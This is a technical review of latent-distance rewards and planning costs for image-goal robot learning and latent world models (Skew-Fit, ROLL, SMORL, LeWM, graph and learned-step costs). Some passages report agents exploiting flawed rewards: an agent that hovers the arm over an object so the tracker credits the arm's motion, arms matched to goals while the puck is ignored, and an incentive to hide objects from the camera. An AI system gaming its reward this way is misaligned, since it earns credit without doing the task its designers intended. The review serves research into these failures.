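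Without the reweighting, the VAE generated practice goals with the object in the same place in the pickup task, the puck often at its starting position, and the door always closed. In the pickup task, the rate at which most earlier methods lifted the object barely changed during training, while Skew-Fit's rate increased substantially. On the pushing task, reweighting roughly halved the final distance.

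Pong and colleagues tested each agent on a physical door with five goal images after every seven and a half minutes of interaction, and judged by eye whether the door had reached the target angle. RIG began to open the door only after five hours. Skew-Fit opened it occasionally after three hours and reached a success rate of 95% after about five and a half hours.

Skew-Fit's simulated results are easier to interpret than RIG's because the metric includes only the puck's position, the door's angle or the lifted object's position, so matching the arm's position to the goal doesn't improve the score. These results show that rewards based on latent distance can teach an agent to manipulate objects when it practises suitable goals.

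Pong and colleagues describe the earlier methods as failing to pay attention to the object, but their experiments measure which goals the agents practised and how often they lifted the object, not whether the reward itself favoured the wrong feature. An agent with collapsed goals would neglect the object even with a perfect distance measure.

In the simulated pickup task, the object is a cube, and Pong and colleagues drew a larger, intangible sphere over it to make it easier for the agent to see. When the object takes up more of the image, the VAE can reduce its reconstruction error more by encoding it. Pong and colleagues did not report what happened without the sphere.

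### Encoding the object separately

Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) argued in *ROLL* that the reward was also flawed. A VAE trained on whole images encodes the arm along with the object, so part of the latent distance depends on the arm's pose. ROLL, short for reinforcement learning with object level learning, removes the arm and the background from the images before computing the reward.

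The procedure starts with 2,000 images of the robot moving at random on an empty table. Software learns the static background from these images, and whatever differs from it must be the robot. The resulting outlines are the labels for training a network to recognise the robot. When someone later adds an object, the program subtracts the background and the robot. The remaining pixels belong to the object, so the method needs no description of it in advance.

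ROLL then uses two VAEs. One encodes the full scene, so that the policy can see where the arm is. The other encodes only the object's pixels, and its latent $z^o$ provides the goal and the reward:

$$r = -\lVert z^o_s - z^o_g \rVert^2$$

The object encoder trains on images of the object at random positions, so it does not depend on an unskilled robot moving the object often enough. With the arm and background removed, the object's position is also the main thing left to reconstruct.

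#### Occlusion

Removing the arm from the image leaves a hole wherever the arm covers the object. In the worst case, the object's image is blank and the latent contains no information about the object's position. Wang and colleagues added a recurrent network (an LSTM), which combines the current image with a memory of earlier ones. During training, they deleted some of the object's pixels from one frame and penalised the networks if the latents changed. The LSTM could keep the latents the same only by inferring the object's position from earlier frames.

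To check this, they deleted 85% of the object's pixels in test frames, then looked up the unoccluded frame with the most similar latent. The true puck positions in the two frames differed by an average of about 1 cm for the full method, 2.2 cm without the penalty, and 3.1 cm with the object VAE alone.

#### Results against Skew-Fit

Wang and colleagues compared ROLL with Skew-Fit on five simulated tasks and scored both by the object's distance from its goal. For a fair comparison, they pre-trained Skew-Fit's VAE on the same scene images as ROLL's. ROLL learned faster and did much better on all the tasks except door opening, where the final results were similar. This exception is unsurprising because an arm opening a door has to stay near the handle, so matching the arm's goal pose also brings the door close to its goal angle.

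Skew-Fit's largest failures were in two pushing tasks with hurdles on the table. When the goal image showed the arm and the puck in different places, its policy aligned the arm and left the puck out of place. Wang and colleagues say in one passage that this always happened and in another that it often did, and they give no count. Still, this is a direct observation of agents matching the wrong feature under a VAE latent distance.

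For each task, they also plotted the true distance between the object and its goal against the latent distance, using many images and a single goal image. The object VAE's distance followed the true distance much more closely than the scene VAE's did. They did not report correlation coefficients, and one goal per task is a small sample, but the plots are better evidence of a faulty reward than poor task performance would be.

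The plots and example runs do not show whether the scene VAE dropped the puck or gave it too little weight, so aligning the arm could have been either a wrong optimum or a local one. The hurdles made pushing harder, but they alone do not explain the failure, because ROLL faced the same hurdles.

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of ROLL on the hurdle task in which the arm often hides the puck:

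| Version of ROLL | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Learned the task |
| Without the occlusion penalty | Learned more slowly, with very large variation between runs |
| Without the LSTM and the penalty | Learned very poorly |
| With the scene VAE in place of the object VAE | Did not learn |

The last row is strong evidence that separating the object from the scene was necessary on this task, but it does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the policy's goal and its practice goals also come from the object latent. The two middle rows show that removing the arm's pixels was not enough without a way to handle occlusion.

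ROLL's advantage depends partly on how one interprets the goal image. Read literally, an image with the arm on the left and the puck on the right specifies both positions, and Skew-Fit treats both as part of the goal. Wang and colleagues assume that the person who took the picture cares only about the object, which is reasonable for most manipulation tasks. But ROLL provides no way to specify a particular arm pose, needs a static background, and treats every new object on the table as part of the goal.

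### Rewarding one object at a time

ROLL puts all the objects in a scene into a single latent, so a large object can still dominate a small one. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) introduced SMORL, a method that gives each object its own latent. SMORL uses a model called SCALOR, which finds the objects in a video and describes each with separate vectors for its appearance ("what") and its position and size ("where").

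During training, the goal is a new position for one object. The program finds the detected object whose appearance is closest to the goal object's and rewards the agent for bringing it closer:

$$r = \begin{cases} -\lVert z^{\text{where}}_{k} - z^{\text{where}}_{g} \rVert & \text{if } \lVert z^{\text{what}}_{k} - z^{\text{what}}_{g} \rVert < \alpha \\ r_{\text{no goal}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

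Here $k$ is the best-matching object, $\alpha$ is a threshold on appearance, and $r_{\text{no goal}}$ is a fixed negative reward for scenes with no matching object. The distance does not include the arm's pose or the other objects, and a small puck counts as much as a large one if the model detects it.

At test time, the agent receives a complete goal image and works on the objects in it one at a time, moving to the next after a fixed number of steps. This assumes that moving one object does not push another out of place, although the agent can return to an object later.

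#### An agent that exploited the tracker

Zadaianchuk and colleagues first tried the simpler method of recognising the goal object by its SCALOR identity. SCALOR assigns each object an identity and carries it from one video frame to the next, so the reward could use the position of the detection with the goal object's identity.

The agent learned to hold the arm directly above the object. SCALOR assumes that two objects cannot be in the same place, but in a camera image an arm can cover the object below it. When this happened, SCALOR transferred the object's identity to the arm. The agent then only had to move the arm to the goal position for the reward to rise as if the object had moved.

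This is the clearest example of a wrong optimum among these methods, because the agent earned the maximum reward without moving the object. The tracker's mistake caused this, not a large object outweighing a small one. Zadaianchuk and colleagues observed the behaviour during development and did not count how often it occurred. The behaviour also shows that separating the objects helps only if the agent cannot change which object the program measures.

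Matching by appearance fixed this problem because the arm and the object look different. In a plot of 3,000 detections, the appearance vectors for the arm and each of the three objects formed well-separated groups, and false detections formed a small extra group.

If the penalty for having no match is smaller than the object's distance from the goal, the agent can also improve its reward by hiding the object from the camera. For example, with a penalty of 0.75, hiding an object 1.2 units from its goal would raise the reward from −1.2 to −0.75. A larger penalty removes this incentive but also punishes useful pushes in which the arm briefly covers the object. Zadaianchuk and colleagues used different penalties for different tasks and did not report agents hiding objects.

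#### Results with several objects

Zadaianchuk and colleagues scored agents by the average distance of all the pucks from their goals at the end of an episode, without counting the arm. They first gave the agents true positions, which removed any problem with vision. When the task was to rearrange pucks from random starting positions, SAC with HER did about as well as SMORL with two pucks. With three or four pucks, SMORL still made progress, but SAC with HER could not rearrange any. The search for the baseline's settings took more than 500 runs, so poor tuning alone does not explain its failure.

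This result suggests that an agent may struggle when the reward requires all the objects to reach their goals at once, even if it knows every position exactly, so better encoding cannot solve this problem. Splitting the goal into single-object goals makes the task easier and also prevents one object from outweighing another.

With camera images and one or two pucks, SMORL did about as well as the best baseline on simple pushing, and significantly better than RIG and Skew-Fit on rearrangement. RIG showed no progress on rearranging two pucks after a million steps. SMORL was significantly worse than SAC with true positions, and Zadaianchuk and colleagues suspected that occlusion, noisy detections and imperfect matching caused the gap.

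They also measured how well the representations separated the coordinates of different objects. SCALOR's position vectors did this much better than a VAE's latent, which tended to mix several coordinates. They suggested that the coordinates were hard for the VAE to separate because they all varied by similar amounts. This result shows a weakness in the representation, but it doesn't show whether RIG or Skew-Fit agents matched the arm instead of the pucks. That is inferred from the agents' poor results.

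*Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (2024) includes a version of SMORL for two camera views. The program has to select the same object in both goal images, which requires explicitly matching objects between the views. A second view could help with occlusion, but each added matching step could introduce an error that bases the reward on the wrong object.

### Thresholds and exact matches

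A designer can reward the agent when the latent distance falls below a threshold, instead of using the distance itself as the reward. This does not help if the encoder has dropped an object, because a state that differs from the goal only in that object has a distance of zero, which is below any threshold. If the encoder has kept the object but given it little weight, a threshold has the same drawback as it does with pixel distance.

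Zhao and colleagues used a threshold more cautiously, as a bonus on top of a true success reward. They recorded a few demonstrations of each task and gave the agent a bonus whenever its latent was close to that of a demonstration frame. "Close" meant within the average latent distance between consecutive demonstration frames, or roughly one step. The program recalculated this threshold as the encoder changed. For a match $n$ steps before the end of a demonstration, the bonus was

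$$\alpha^{n} r_e$$

where $r_e$ is the full bonus and $\alpha$, a number below 1 here, makes it smaller for earlier frames.

If the encoder represents the object poorly, an arm could earn this bonus by repeating the demonstrated movement without the object. Zhao and colleagues limited the harm by making the bonus no larger than the penalty for each step without success. An agent could therefore get a positive reward only by succeeding, not by staying near a demonstration frame.

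Their agents reached a 100% success rate on three physical tasks: reaching a coloured patch, reaching a block and opening a drawer. In simulation, the bonus helped most with moving a can, the longest task, though it slowed learning slightly at the start. These experiments did not test how often the bonus rewarded a false match. The latent came from a VAE trained to predict the effects of actions, so the results provide little evidence about thresholds on a plain VAE's distance.

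*Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* avoids choosing a threshold by rewarding only exact image matches, which relabelling supplies. The latent distance is then something the agent learns from the reward, not the source of the reward. The network's estimate of future reward has the form

$$Q(o, a, g) = \gamma^{\lVert f(\phi(o), a) - \phi(g) \rVert}$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder, $o$ and $g$ are the current and goal images, and $f$ predicts the effect of action $a$ on the latent. If reaching the goal takes $h$ more steps, the correct value is $\gamma^h$, so training pushes the latent distance towards $h$. Two images that look almost the same should end up far apart if it takes many actions to get from one to the other.

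In one successful run through a walled maze, the learned value closely tracked the number of remaining steps, while pixel distance stayed flat and noisy until the agent was near the goal. The method also reduced the final distance to the goal in an open arena and with a simulated Jaco arm. It had difficulty with goals far around the wall, and the arm tended to oscillate around its target, probably in part because a single image does not show velocity.

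None of these three tasks included an object separate from what the agent controlled, so the experiments could not show whether an agent would match an arm's position to the goal and ignore a puck. The training objective does train the encoder to represent the puck's position. If two images differ only in where the puck is, and pushing it from one place to the other takes 20 steps, their latents should be about 20 units apart, however few pixels the puck covers. But the encoder can learn this only from episodes in which the puck moves.

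## Latent distance as the cost in world-model planning

The VAE methods used latent distance as a reward for training a policy. Many recent systems instead use it for planning, without training a policy on it. They train a latent world model, which predicts how actions change the latent, and choose the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the latent of the goal image. The goal enters the system only through this distance, so the distance alone determines what the agent pursues.

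### Planning with the cross-entropy method

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe this procedure for a small model of the same name, usually shortened to LeWM:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latents.
2. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences.
3. For each sequence, the predictor works out the latent step by step up to the last action.
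4. The planner scores each sequence by the squared distance between its final latent $\hat z_H$ and the goal latent $z_g$:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

5. The planner keeps the sequences with the lowest cost, shifts its random draws towards them, and repeats from step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent carries out some or all of the plan, takes a new image and plans again.

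Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method (CEM). In tests by You and colleagues, the planner scored 300 sequences of 25 actions in each round and kept the best 30. Each plan took 30 rounds, so the planner scored 9,000 sequences per plan.

CEM uses the cost only to rank action sequences, so its size does not matter as long as the order is right. The cost depends only on the final latent, so the planner can find a detour that ends closer to the goal within 25 actions, but it ranks a longer detour below staying put.

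### LeWM, DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2

LeWM's encoder and predictor learn together from recorded images and actions, without rewards. Unlike a VAE, LeWM has no decoder and never redraws the image. It belongs to a family called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting latents. Its loss is

$$L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term is the error in predicting the next latent. The encoder could minimise this term alone by giving every image the same latent, a failure known as collapse. Every state would then be at distance zero from every goal. The second term, SIGReg, prevents this by pushing the latents $Z$ towards a normal distribution with the same spread in all directions.

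Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, tested a model without SIGReg. The highest cost among random plans was only about 1.005 times the lowest, compared with 3 to 30 times for the normal model. Success at pushing a block fell from 49.3% to 2.0%.

LeWM does not reconstruct images, so the number of pixels an object covers no longer directly determines whether the latent includes it. But neither term of the loss requires the distance between two latents to match the number of steps between the states they encode.

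Two larger systems plan in a similar way. DINO-WM (Zhou et al., 2025) uses an existing image encoder, DINOv2, unchanged and trains only a predictor. V-JEPA 2 (Assran et al., 2025) uses an encoder trained on a very large collection of internet video. Its robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how actions change the encoding and compares the result with the encoding of a goal image. According to You et al., V-JEPA 2 sums the absolute differences between the two latents instead of using Euclidean distance.

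Maes and colleagues tested LeWM on four simulated tasks, which later papers also use. The table gives the success rules that You and colleagues applied.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Move a dot to a point in another room, through a doorway | Within 16 pixels of the goal |
| Reacher | Bring an arm with two joints into a given pose | Joint error below 0.05 rad |
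| Cube | Move a cube with a robot arm | Cube within 4 cm of its goal position |
| PushT | Push a T-shaped block into a given pose | Pusher and block within 20 pixels, block angle within 20° |

The start and the goal come from the same recorded episode, a fixed number of steps apart. You et al. gave the agent twice that number of steps to reach the goal, and discarded pairs in which the start already met the success rule. Without this filter, 38% of Cube pairs would meet the rule at the start. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, kept such pairs and found that doing nothing succeeded in 56% of their Cube trials with goals 25 steps away. Success rates from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the task and model names match.

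### False low-cost regions in TwoRoom

In tests by You and colleagues, LeWM's success rate on TwoRoom fell from 91% with goals 25 steps away to 66% at 50 steps and 27% at 75. In every failed episode they looked at, the agent got stuck in one area. This happened even though TwoRoom looks like the easiest of the four tasks, since the image depends only on the position of the dot.

To find out why, they placed the dot at each of 1,882 permitted positions, encoded the images and computed the cost of each position for a given goal. The cost was lowest at the goal and rose sharply a short distance away. Farther away it stopped rising, and some distant regions had a much lower cost than their surroundings. In three failures they examined, the agent ended at positions with costs in the lowest 3%, 5% and 30% of the map, although it still had 83 to 109 pixels to travel.

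For one of these goals, they compared the cost with the length of the shortest route. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank everything in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal and −0.17 over the whole map. An agent within 16 pixels has already succeeded, so in this case the cost was reliable only where the agent no longer needed guidance. This is only one plotted example, and the cost evidently helps over longer distances for many other goals, since the agent reached 91% of the nearer ones.

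The distant regions are only local optima, because the goal itself still has a cost of zero. The latents also still encoded the dot's position. You et al. laid the 192-dimensional latents out on a flat map in several ways. Methods that use only each latent's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the two rooms, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between distances on the map and in the rooms. A method designed to preserve all Euclidean distances folded the rooms onto each other, and its correlation was only 0.32. Here, unlike with the VAE in the U-shaped maze, the problem is clearly how the latents are arranged.

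The explanation from You et al. is that the latents lie near a curved surface. Suppose they lie on an arc that is three quarters of a circle of radius 1, with the goal at one end.

| Position on the arc | Straight-line distance to the goal | Distance along the arc |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 1.85 | 2.36 |
| Two thirds of the way from the goal | 2.00 | 3.14 |
| Far end | 1.41 | 4.71 |

An agent at the far end has to travel the whole arc, but its straight-line distance to the goal rises from 1.41 to 2.00 before it starts to fall. Unless the agent can get past that rise within one plan, it stays where it is.

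### Measuring distance along a graph

The repair that You and colleagues propose leaves the encoder and predictor unchanged. They encode 5,000 recorded images and link two latents if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. Each link is as long as the Euclidean distance between the two. The distance between any two latents in the graph is then the length of the shortest chain of links. To score a plan, the program attaches its final latent $q$ and the goal latent $g$ to their four nearest points in the graph and computes

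$$C(q,g) = \min_{i,j}\left[\lVert q - v_i \rVert + D_{ij} + \lVert v_j - g \rVert\right]$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are points near $q$ and $g$, and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between them in the graph. If $q$ and $g$ are already neighbours, the program uses the plain distance between them.

| Task | Steps to the goal | Success with Euclidean cost | Success with graph cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 25 | 91% | 99.8% |
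| TwoRoom | 75 | 27% | 95% |
| Reacher | 25 | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Reacher | 100 | 81% | 100% |
| Cube | 25 | 48% | 58% |
| Cube | 100 | 35% | 51% |
| PushT | 25 | 91% | 91% |
| PushT | 100 | 13% | 28% |

Each row covers 300 start-goal pairs, with three planner runs per pair. The pattern was similar with the weights Maes and colleagues released, so it does not depend on one training run.

The graph cost could also help by penalising predicted latents that are far from the recorded ones. A planner that tries thousands of sequences may find one whose predicted latent is close to the goal only because the prediction is wrong, and such latents tend to be unlike any real image. You and colleagues tested this by keeping the penalty but replacing the chains with straight lines. Success in TwoRoom with the farthest goals rose from 27% to 41%, well short of the 95% reached with the chains, and on most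 other settings the change was small or negative. Following the chains therefore accounts for most of the gain.

At the longest offset of each task, searching four times as many candidate sequences raised the success rate with the Euclidean cost by at most 3.2 percentage points. The graph cost made each planning round at most 7% slower.

The graph links two states when their images have similar latents, which doesn't guarantee that the agent can move from one to the other. It could join two states that look almost alike but have a wall between them. This does not seem to have been a problem in TwoRoom. Contact with objects is harder, as You and colleagues point out, because a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks much like one holding it, but only the second can lift the cube. They also drew all goals from the recordings used to train the model, so it is unclear how well the graph would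 handle unfamiliar goals.

### Planning with a perfect predictor

A planner can fail because its cost is misleading or because its predictions are wrong. To separate these causes, You and colleagues replaced LeWM's predictor with the simulator. The simulator carried out each candidate action sequence and the encoder processed the resulting image, so the final latent was always correct. They tested this on 100 pairs per setting with one run of the planner.

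| Task and steps to the goal | Euclidean, learned predictor | Euclidean, perfect predictor | Graph, learned predictor | Graph, perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| PushT, 50 | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| PushT, 100 | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

In TwoRoom, perfect predictions did not improve success with the Euclidean cost. Success was 5 to 8 points lower than with the learned predictor at all three distances. Each drop could be chance, but an improvement as large as the one from the graph cost would have been obvious. Better predictions did help on Cube and in some PushT settings, so prediction error and the Euclidean cost both contribute to failures there. Even with a perfect predictor and the graph cost, about a quarter of the Cube trials failed.

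On Cube, Sommer and Schilling found that LeWM sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even though the gripper had missed it. A plan based on such a prediction can have a very low cost while the real cube stays on the table, and no change to the distance formula will fix that. They retrained the model on episodes that included these failures, which made the false grasps much rarer and raised success with their own planner from 92.7% to 95.0%.

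### Saturation and decoded positions

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) reached a similar diagnosis using a different method. The study covers only TwoRoom, with four trained models and one random seed for each. Most of it uses a reproduction of LeWM that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away.

Singh first checked the predictor. Its error 75 steps ahead was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner looks only 25 steps ahead. The predictor was therefore not the main problem. Singh then encoded images of many positions and compared latent distance with true distance over 7,140 pairs:

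| True distance | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance rises mostly in the first 40 units, then levels off, and falls by about 4% beyond about 120 units. Because the fall is so small, the flat stretch may do more harm than the decline. Latent distance therefore gives the planner little guidance when the goal is far away. Of the 37 failures with distant goals, 26 ended farther from the goal than they had started.

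The latents still contained the position. Singh used images of 350 known positions to fit a linear formula that converts a latent into coordinates. On 150 other positions, the formula had an R² of 0.992 and an average error of 1.7 units.

This suggests a simple fix, which is to decode the predicted and goal latents into coordinates and use the distance between those coordinates as the cost. With this change alone, success on goals 100 steps away rose from 13 to 44 out of 50 trials. Fitting the formula requires true positions, which are available from a simulator but not from a camera. Like the dense Fetch reward, the new cost is a straight-line distance, so it ignores the wall between the rooms.

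### Predicting the number of steps

A cost that estimates the number of remaining steps would account for the wall. This idea predates LeWM. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* trained latents so that the distance between them matched the number of steps, and two other early systems learned a separate function to estimate that number.

Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, used a learned number of steps as a planning cost. One could train a network to predict how many steps separate two frames of a recording, but recorded robots seldom take the shortest route, so the estimates would be too high. Tian and colleagues instead trained a value function $Q$ with the same exact-match reward as the image-embedding method, and recovered the number of steps $d$ on the shortest route from it:

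$$d = \log_\gamma Q$$

For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a value of 0.59 means five steps.

They also expected the network to rely too much on the arm's position, which is a good predictor of how far apart two states are. To counter this, they trained on goals in which the arm's pose nearly matched its pose in the current image. In most of these pairs the objects were in different places, so the network had to use them to tell the states apart. On every task, including closing a drawer with a physical robot, their method did at least 50% better in relative terms than planners using earlier costs.

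LEXA, the system introduced in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca et al., 2021), trains a goal-reaching policy on predictions from a world model. It can use either of two rewards. One is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two latents:

$$r = \frac{z \cdot z_g}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert z_g \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the latents (1, 0) and (3, 0) get a perfect score of 1 even if they stand for different states. It can therefore have a wrong optimum that Euclidean distance does not. LEXA's other reward is temporal distance. A network learns to predict how many steps apart two states are in the same predicted run, and the reward is the negative of that number. *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* (2024) writes the network's target as $k/H$ for two states that are $k$ steps apart, where $H$ scales the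 number of steps. The training data come from the world model, so learning the distance takes no extra time on a robot. But the runs follow LEXA's own policy, so the distances include any detours it takes.

Singh's second repair for LeWM works in much the same way. Singh trained a small network to predict the number of frames between two latents from the same recorded episode, without giving it any positions. Using its prediction as the planning cost raised success on the distant goals to 49 out of 50 trials.

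The network predicted straight-line distance less accurately than the linear formula, but it partly accounted for the wall. Singh compared pairs of positions separated by the same straight-line distance, some in the same room and some on opposite sides of the wall. The predicted number of steps was 24% higher across the wall, while squared latent distance was 4% lower. Singh concludes that a planning cost should measure reachability. This is plausible, but the evidence for it here is a difference of five trials out of 50 (44 versus 49).

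The order was reversed when Singh repeated the test with the weights that Maes and colleagues had released:

| Cost | Singh's main model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 34% |

Singh's explanation is that the network learned from latents of real images, but the planner applies it to predicted latents. The released predictor is less accurate, so its latents are less like real ones. On these, the network's average error rose from 10.4 to 18.0 frames (74%). A linear formula works better on unfamiliar inputs.

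However, the 34% comes from a second version of the network, which Singh had also trained on predicted latents. Its error was only 11% higher on predicted latents than on real ones, yet it still did much worse than the linear formula, so the mismatch in training data is probably not the whole explanation. CEM may have found sequences for which the network's estimate was far too low. These can be too rare to affect the average error much, but a planner that picks the lowest estimate among thousands will tend to choose them.

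*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* shows that the fault also occurs with encoders other than LeWM's. Its cost maps for DINOv2 and I-JEPA, both general-purpose image encoders, contain regions that look close to the goal but lie across a wall. The paper's repair is a small network, called an adapter, that transforms the latents before the planner compares them. The adapter learns from the order of images in successful runs, assuming that later images are usually closer to the goal.

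This requires some successful runs to begin with. Raw latent distance works well enough near the goal to supply them, so training starts there and moves outwards as the adapter improves. In a two-room task called DotWall, success on 50 test cases rose from 54% to 98%. Most of the gain came from goals in the other room, where successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25. The method needs an outside signal of when a run has succeeded, and it used 6,121 practice runs in DotWall.

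### Why accurate prediction does not fix the distances

One might expect a model that predicts perfectly to have sensible distances as well. Sommer and Schilling prove that it need not. Suppose an encoder $E$ and a predictor $h$ are exact, so that the predicted latent always equals the encoding of the true next state. Take any matrix $A$ that has an inverse and define

$$E_A(s) = A\,E(s), \qquad h_A(z, a) = A\,h(A^{-1}z,\, a)$$

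The new predictor undoes the transformation, applies the old predictor and transforms the result, so the new model is also exact, but its distances can be very different. By the theorem, if the directions from a state to two goals are not parallel in latent space, there are two equally exact models that rank the goals' distances in opposite orders, by an arbitrarily large ratio. Because Euclidean distance is symmetric, the same holds when a planner compares the distances from two possible outcomes to one goal.

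In a two-dimensional example, the goal is at (0, 0), a step to the right adds (1, 0) to the latent, and a step up adds (0, 1). The second model multiplies the first coordinate by 4, so a step to the right adds (4, 0).

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the goal | 1 | 2 |
| Latent in the first model | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Distance to the goal in the first model | 1 | 2 |
| Latent in the second model | (4, 0) | (0, 2) |
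| Distance to the goal in the second model | 4 | 2 |

Both models predict every step exactly, but a planner using the first model prefers outcome A, which is closer to the goal, while one using the second prefers outcome B.

LeWM's regulariser discourages this change, because SIGReg pushes the latents towards equal spread in all directions, but it does not determine the distances either. The proof uses matrices, but the same argument works for any invertible transformation, such as rotating each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This rotation leaves a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions unchanged. Suppose the goal is at (1, 0), outcome A at (2, 0) and outcome B at (0, 1). Outcome A is closer to the goal, at a distance of 1 compared with 1.41 for B. If the transformation turns points at radius 2 by half a circle and leaves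 those at radius 1 alone, A moves to (−2, 0) and its distance becomes 3, so B is now closer.

Sommer and Schilling say that latent distance can still be a good cost. The theorem shows only that good predictions are not evidence that it is. They also point out that the number of steps between two states can depend on the direction of travel. An arm may be able to knock a cube off a table in one step and have no way to get it back. Euclidean distance between latents cannot represent this because it is the same in both directions. The graph cost has the same limitation, and so does Singh's network, which averages over the two directions.

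### Training the encoder to predict actions

The repairs described so far change how the planner measures distance, but Wang and colleagues kept the Euclidean cost and changed the encoder's training. Their model, DA-LeWM, adds two small networks to LeWM during training and discards them before planning. One predicts which action led from one latent to the next. The other predicts the demonstrator's action from the current latent and a goal latent.

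To test whether the cost was better, they took 30 pairs of start and goal in PushT and drew 64 random action sequences for each pair. They ranked the sequences once by latent cost and once by how close each came to the goal in the simulator, then computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings. They also tested how well linear models could predict information such as the state from the latents.

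| Training | Ranking agreement | PushT success |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| LeWM with the first network only | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| DA-LeWM (both networks) | 0.41 | 92.7% |

The R² values of the linear formulas differed by at most 0.03 across the three models. The information in the latents therefore does not determine how well a planner can use them, which fits the results from TwoRoom.

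The ranking score does not fully explain success either. The model with only the first network ranked random plans as well as DA-LeWM did, but its success rate was 29 points lower. Wang and colleagues also measured agreement at later stages of the search. With DA-LeWM, it fell from 0.54 among the first random plans to 0.25 halfway through and about zero among the final candidates. The other models showed the same decline. The latent cost is apparently useful for finding a promising group of plans but not for identifying the best one within it. This does little harm if all the remaining plans are good.

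The simulator's measure also has a weakness, because it weights all its components equally. It is the Euclidean distance over seven numbers, including the positions of the pusher and the block, the block's angle and the pusher's velocity. If positions are in pixels and the angle is in radians, turning the block half a circle counts about as much as moving it 3 pixels. A plan that leaves the block badly turned could then score as nearly perfect, which is similar to the problem with position and rotation in the Shadow Hand tasks.

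The gain from 49.3% to 92.7% was measured after a single pass over the training data, with one training run per model. After ten passes, DA-LeWM reached 98.7% on PushT, compared with the 96% that Maes and colleagues had reported for LeWM. Wang and colleagues found that DA-LeWM stayed ahead of their own LeWM runs throughout the ten passes, but the early gap reflects the models' learning speed more than their final performance.

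### Where latent distance works

Plain latent distance is often good enough for nearby goals. In tests by You and colleagues, planning with the Euclidean cost succeeded in over 99% of the TwoRoom and Reacher trials whose goals were in the physically closest fifth.

A learned cost can also lower the success rate. Sommer and Schilling trained a critic to estimate the number of steps to the goal and compared it with latent distance, using CEM for both. With LeWM on TwoRoom, the critic raised success on goals 100 steps away from 13% to 73%. On Reacher, latent distance did better than the critic, with 98.7% success compared with 88.0% at the looser tolerance and 80.3% compared with 63.3% at the stricter one. Latent distance also did better on Reacher with PLDM, another latent world model. Reacher has no walls, so straight-line distance is less likely to be misleading, and the critic's errors may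 outweigh its benefits.

Latent distance does not always saturate in models of this type. In two of the four models that Singh tested, it kept rising with true distance over the whole range. These two reached 80% and 66% of the distant goals with the ordinary cost, while the two in which it levelled off reached 26% and 14%. The better pair used one past frame instead of three and a simpler encoding of actions, but the pairs differed in other ways too, so the cause is unknown. Singh also states that success was higher in models with less accurate predictions. The figures for the three models with a reported error do not fully support this, because the least accurate model did best but the most accurate came second.

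Direct evidence that latent distance falls along a successful run is scarce. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) plots one run of a planner whose model predicts several possible futures. After the first 25-step plan, the latent of the agent's actual state was close to the goal latent, and the predicted outcomes of the best plans had converged around it. The planner's cost also included a bonus for exploring uncertain outcomes, so latent distance was not the only thing guiding the agent.

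## Latent distance compared with the success test on the same trials

Whether a low latent distance means success depends on the success test as well as on the encoder.

### The PushT and Cube tests

PushT measures positions on a canvas 512 units wide. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, spell out the rule used to evaluate LeWM. If $e_p$ is the pusher's distance from its position in the goal, $e_b$ is the block's, and $\Delta\theta$ is the error in the block's angle, success requires

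$$\sqrt{e_p^2 + e_b^2} < 20 \quad \text{and} \quad |\Delta\theta| < 20^\circ$$

| Pusher error | Block error | Combined error | Position limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 21.0 | Failed |
| 10 | 15 | 18.0 | Met |
| 0 | 19 | 19.0 | Met |

The success test, like the latent distance, can reward matching the pusher's target position. A trial fails if the pusher stops 21 units from its target, even if the block is perfectly placed, while a trial with the block 19 units off can pass if the pusher is exactly on target.

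Hara and Suzuki found that the pusher contributed a median of 86% of the squared error across 2,000 LeWM trials. In *Search or Scoring?* (2026), Jia, Liu and colleagues judged 64 PushT plans by the official test and by one that ignores the pusher. The block was within 20 units and 20° of its goal in 53 trials, but only 44 passed the official test.

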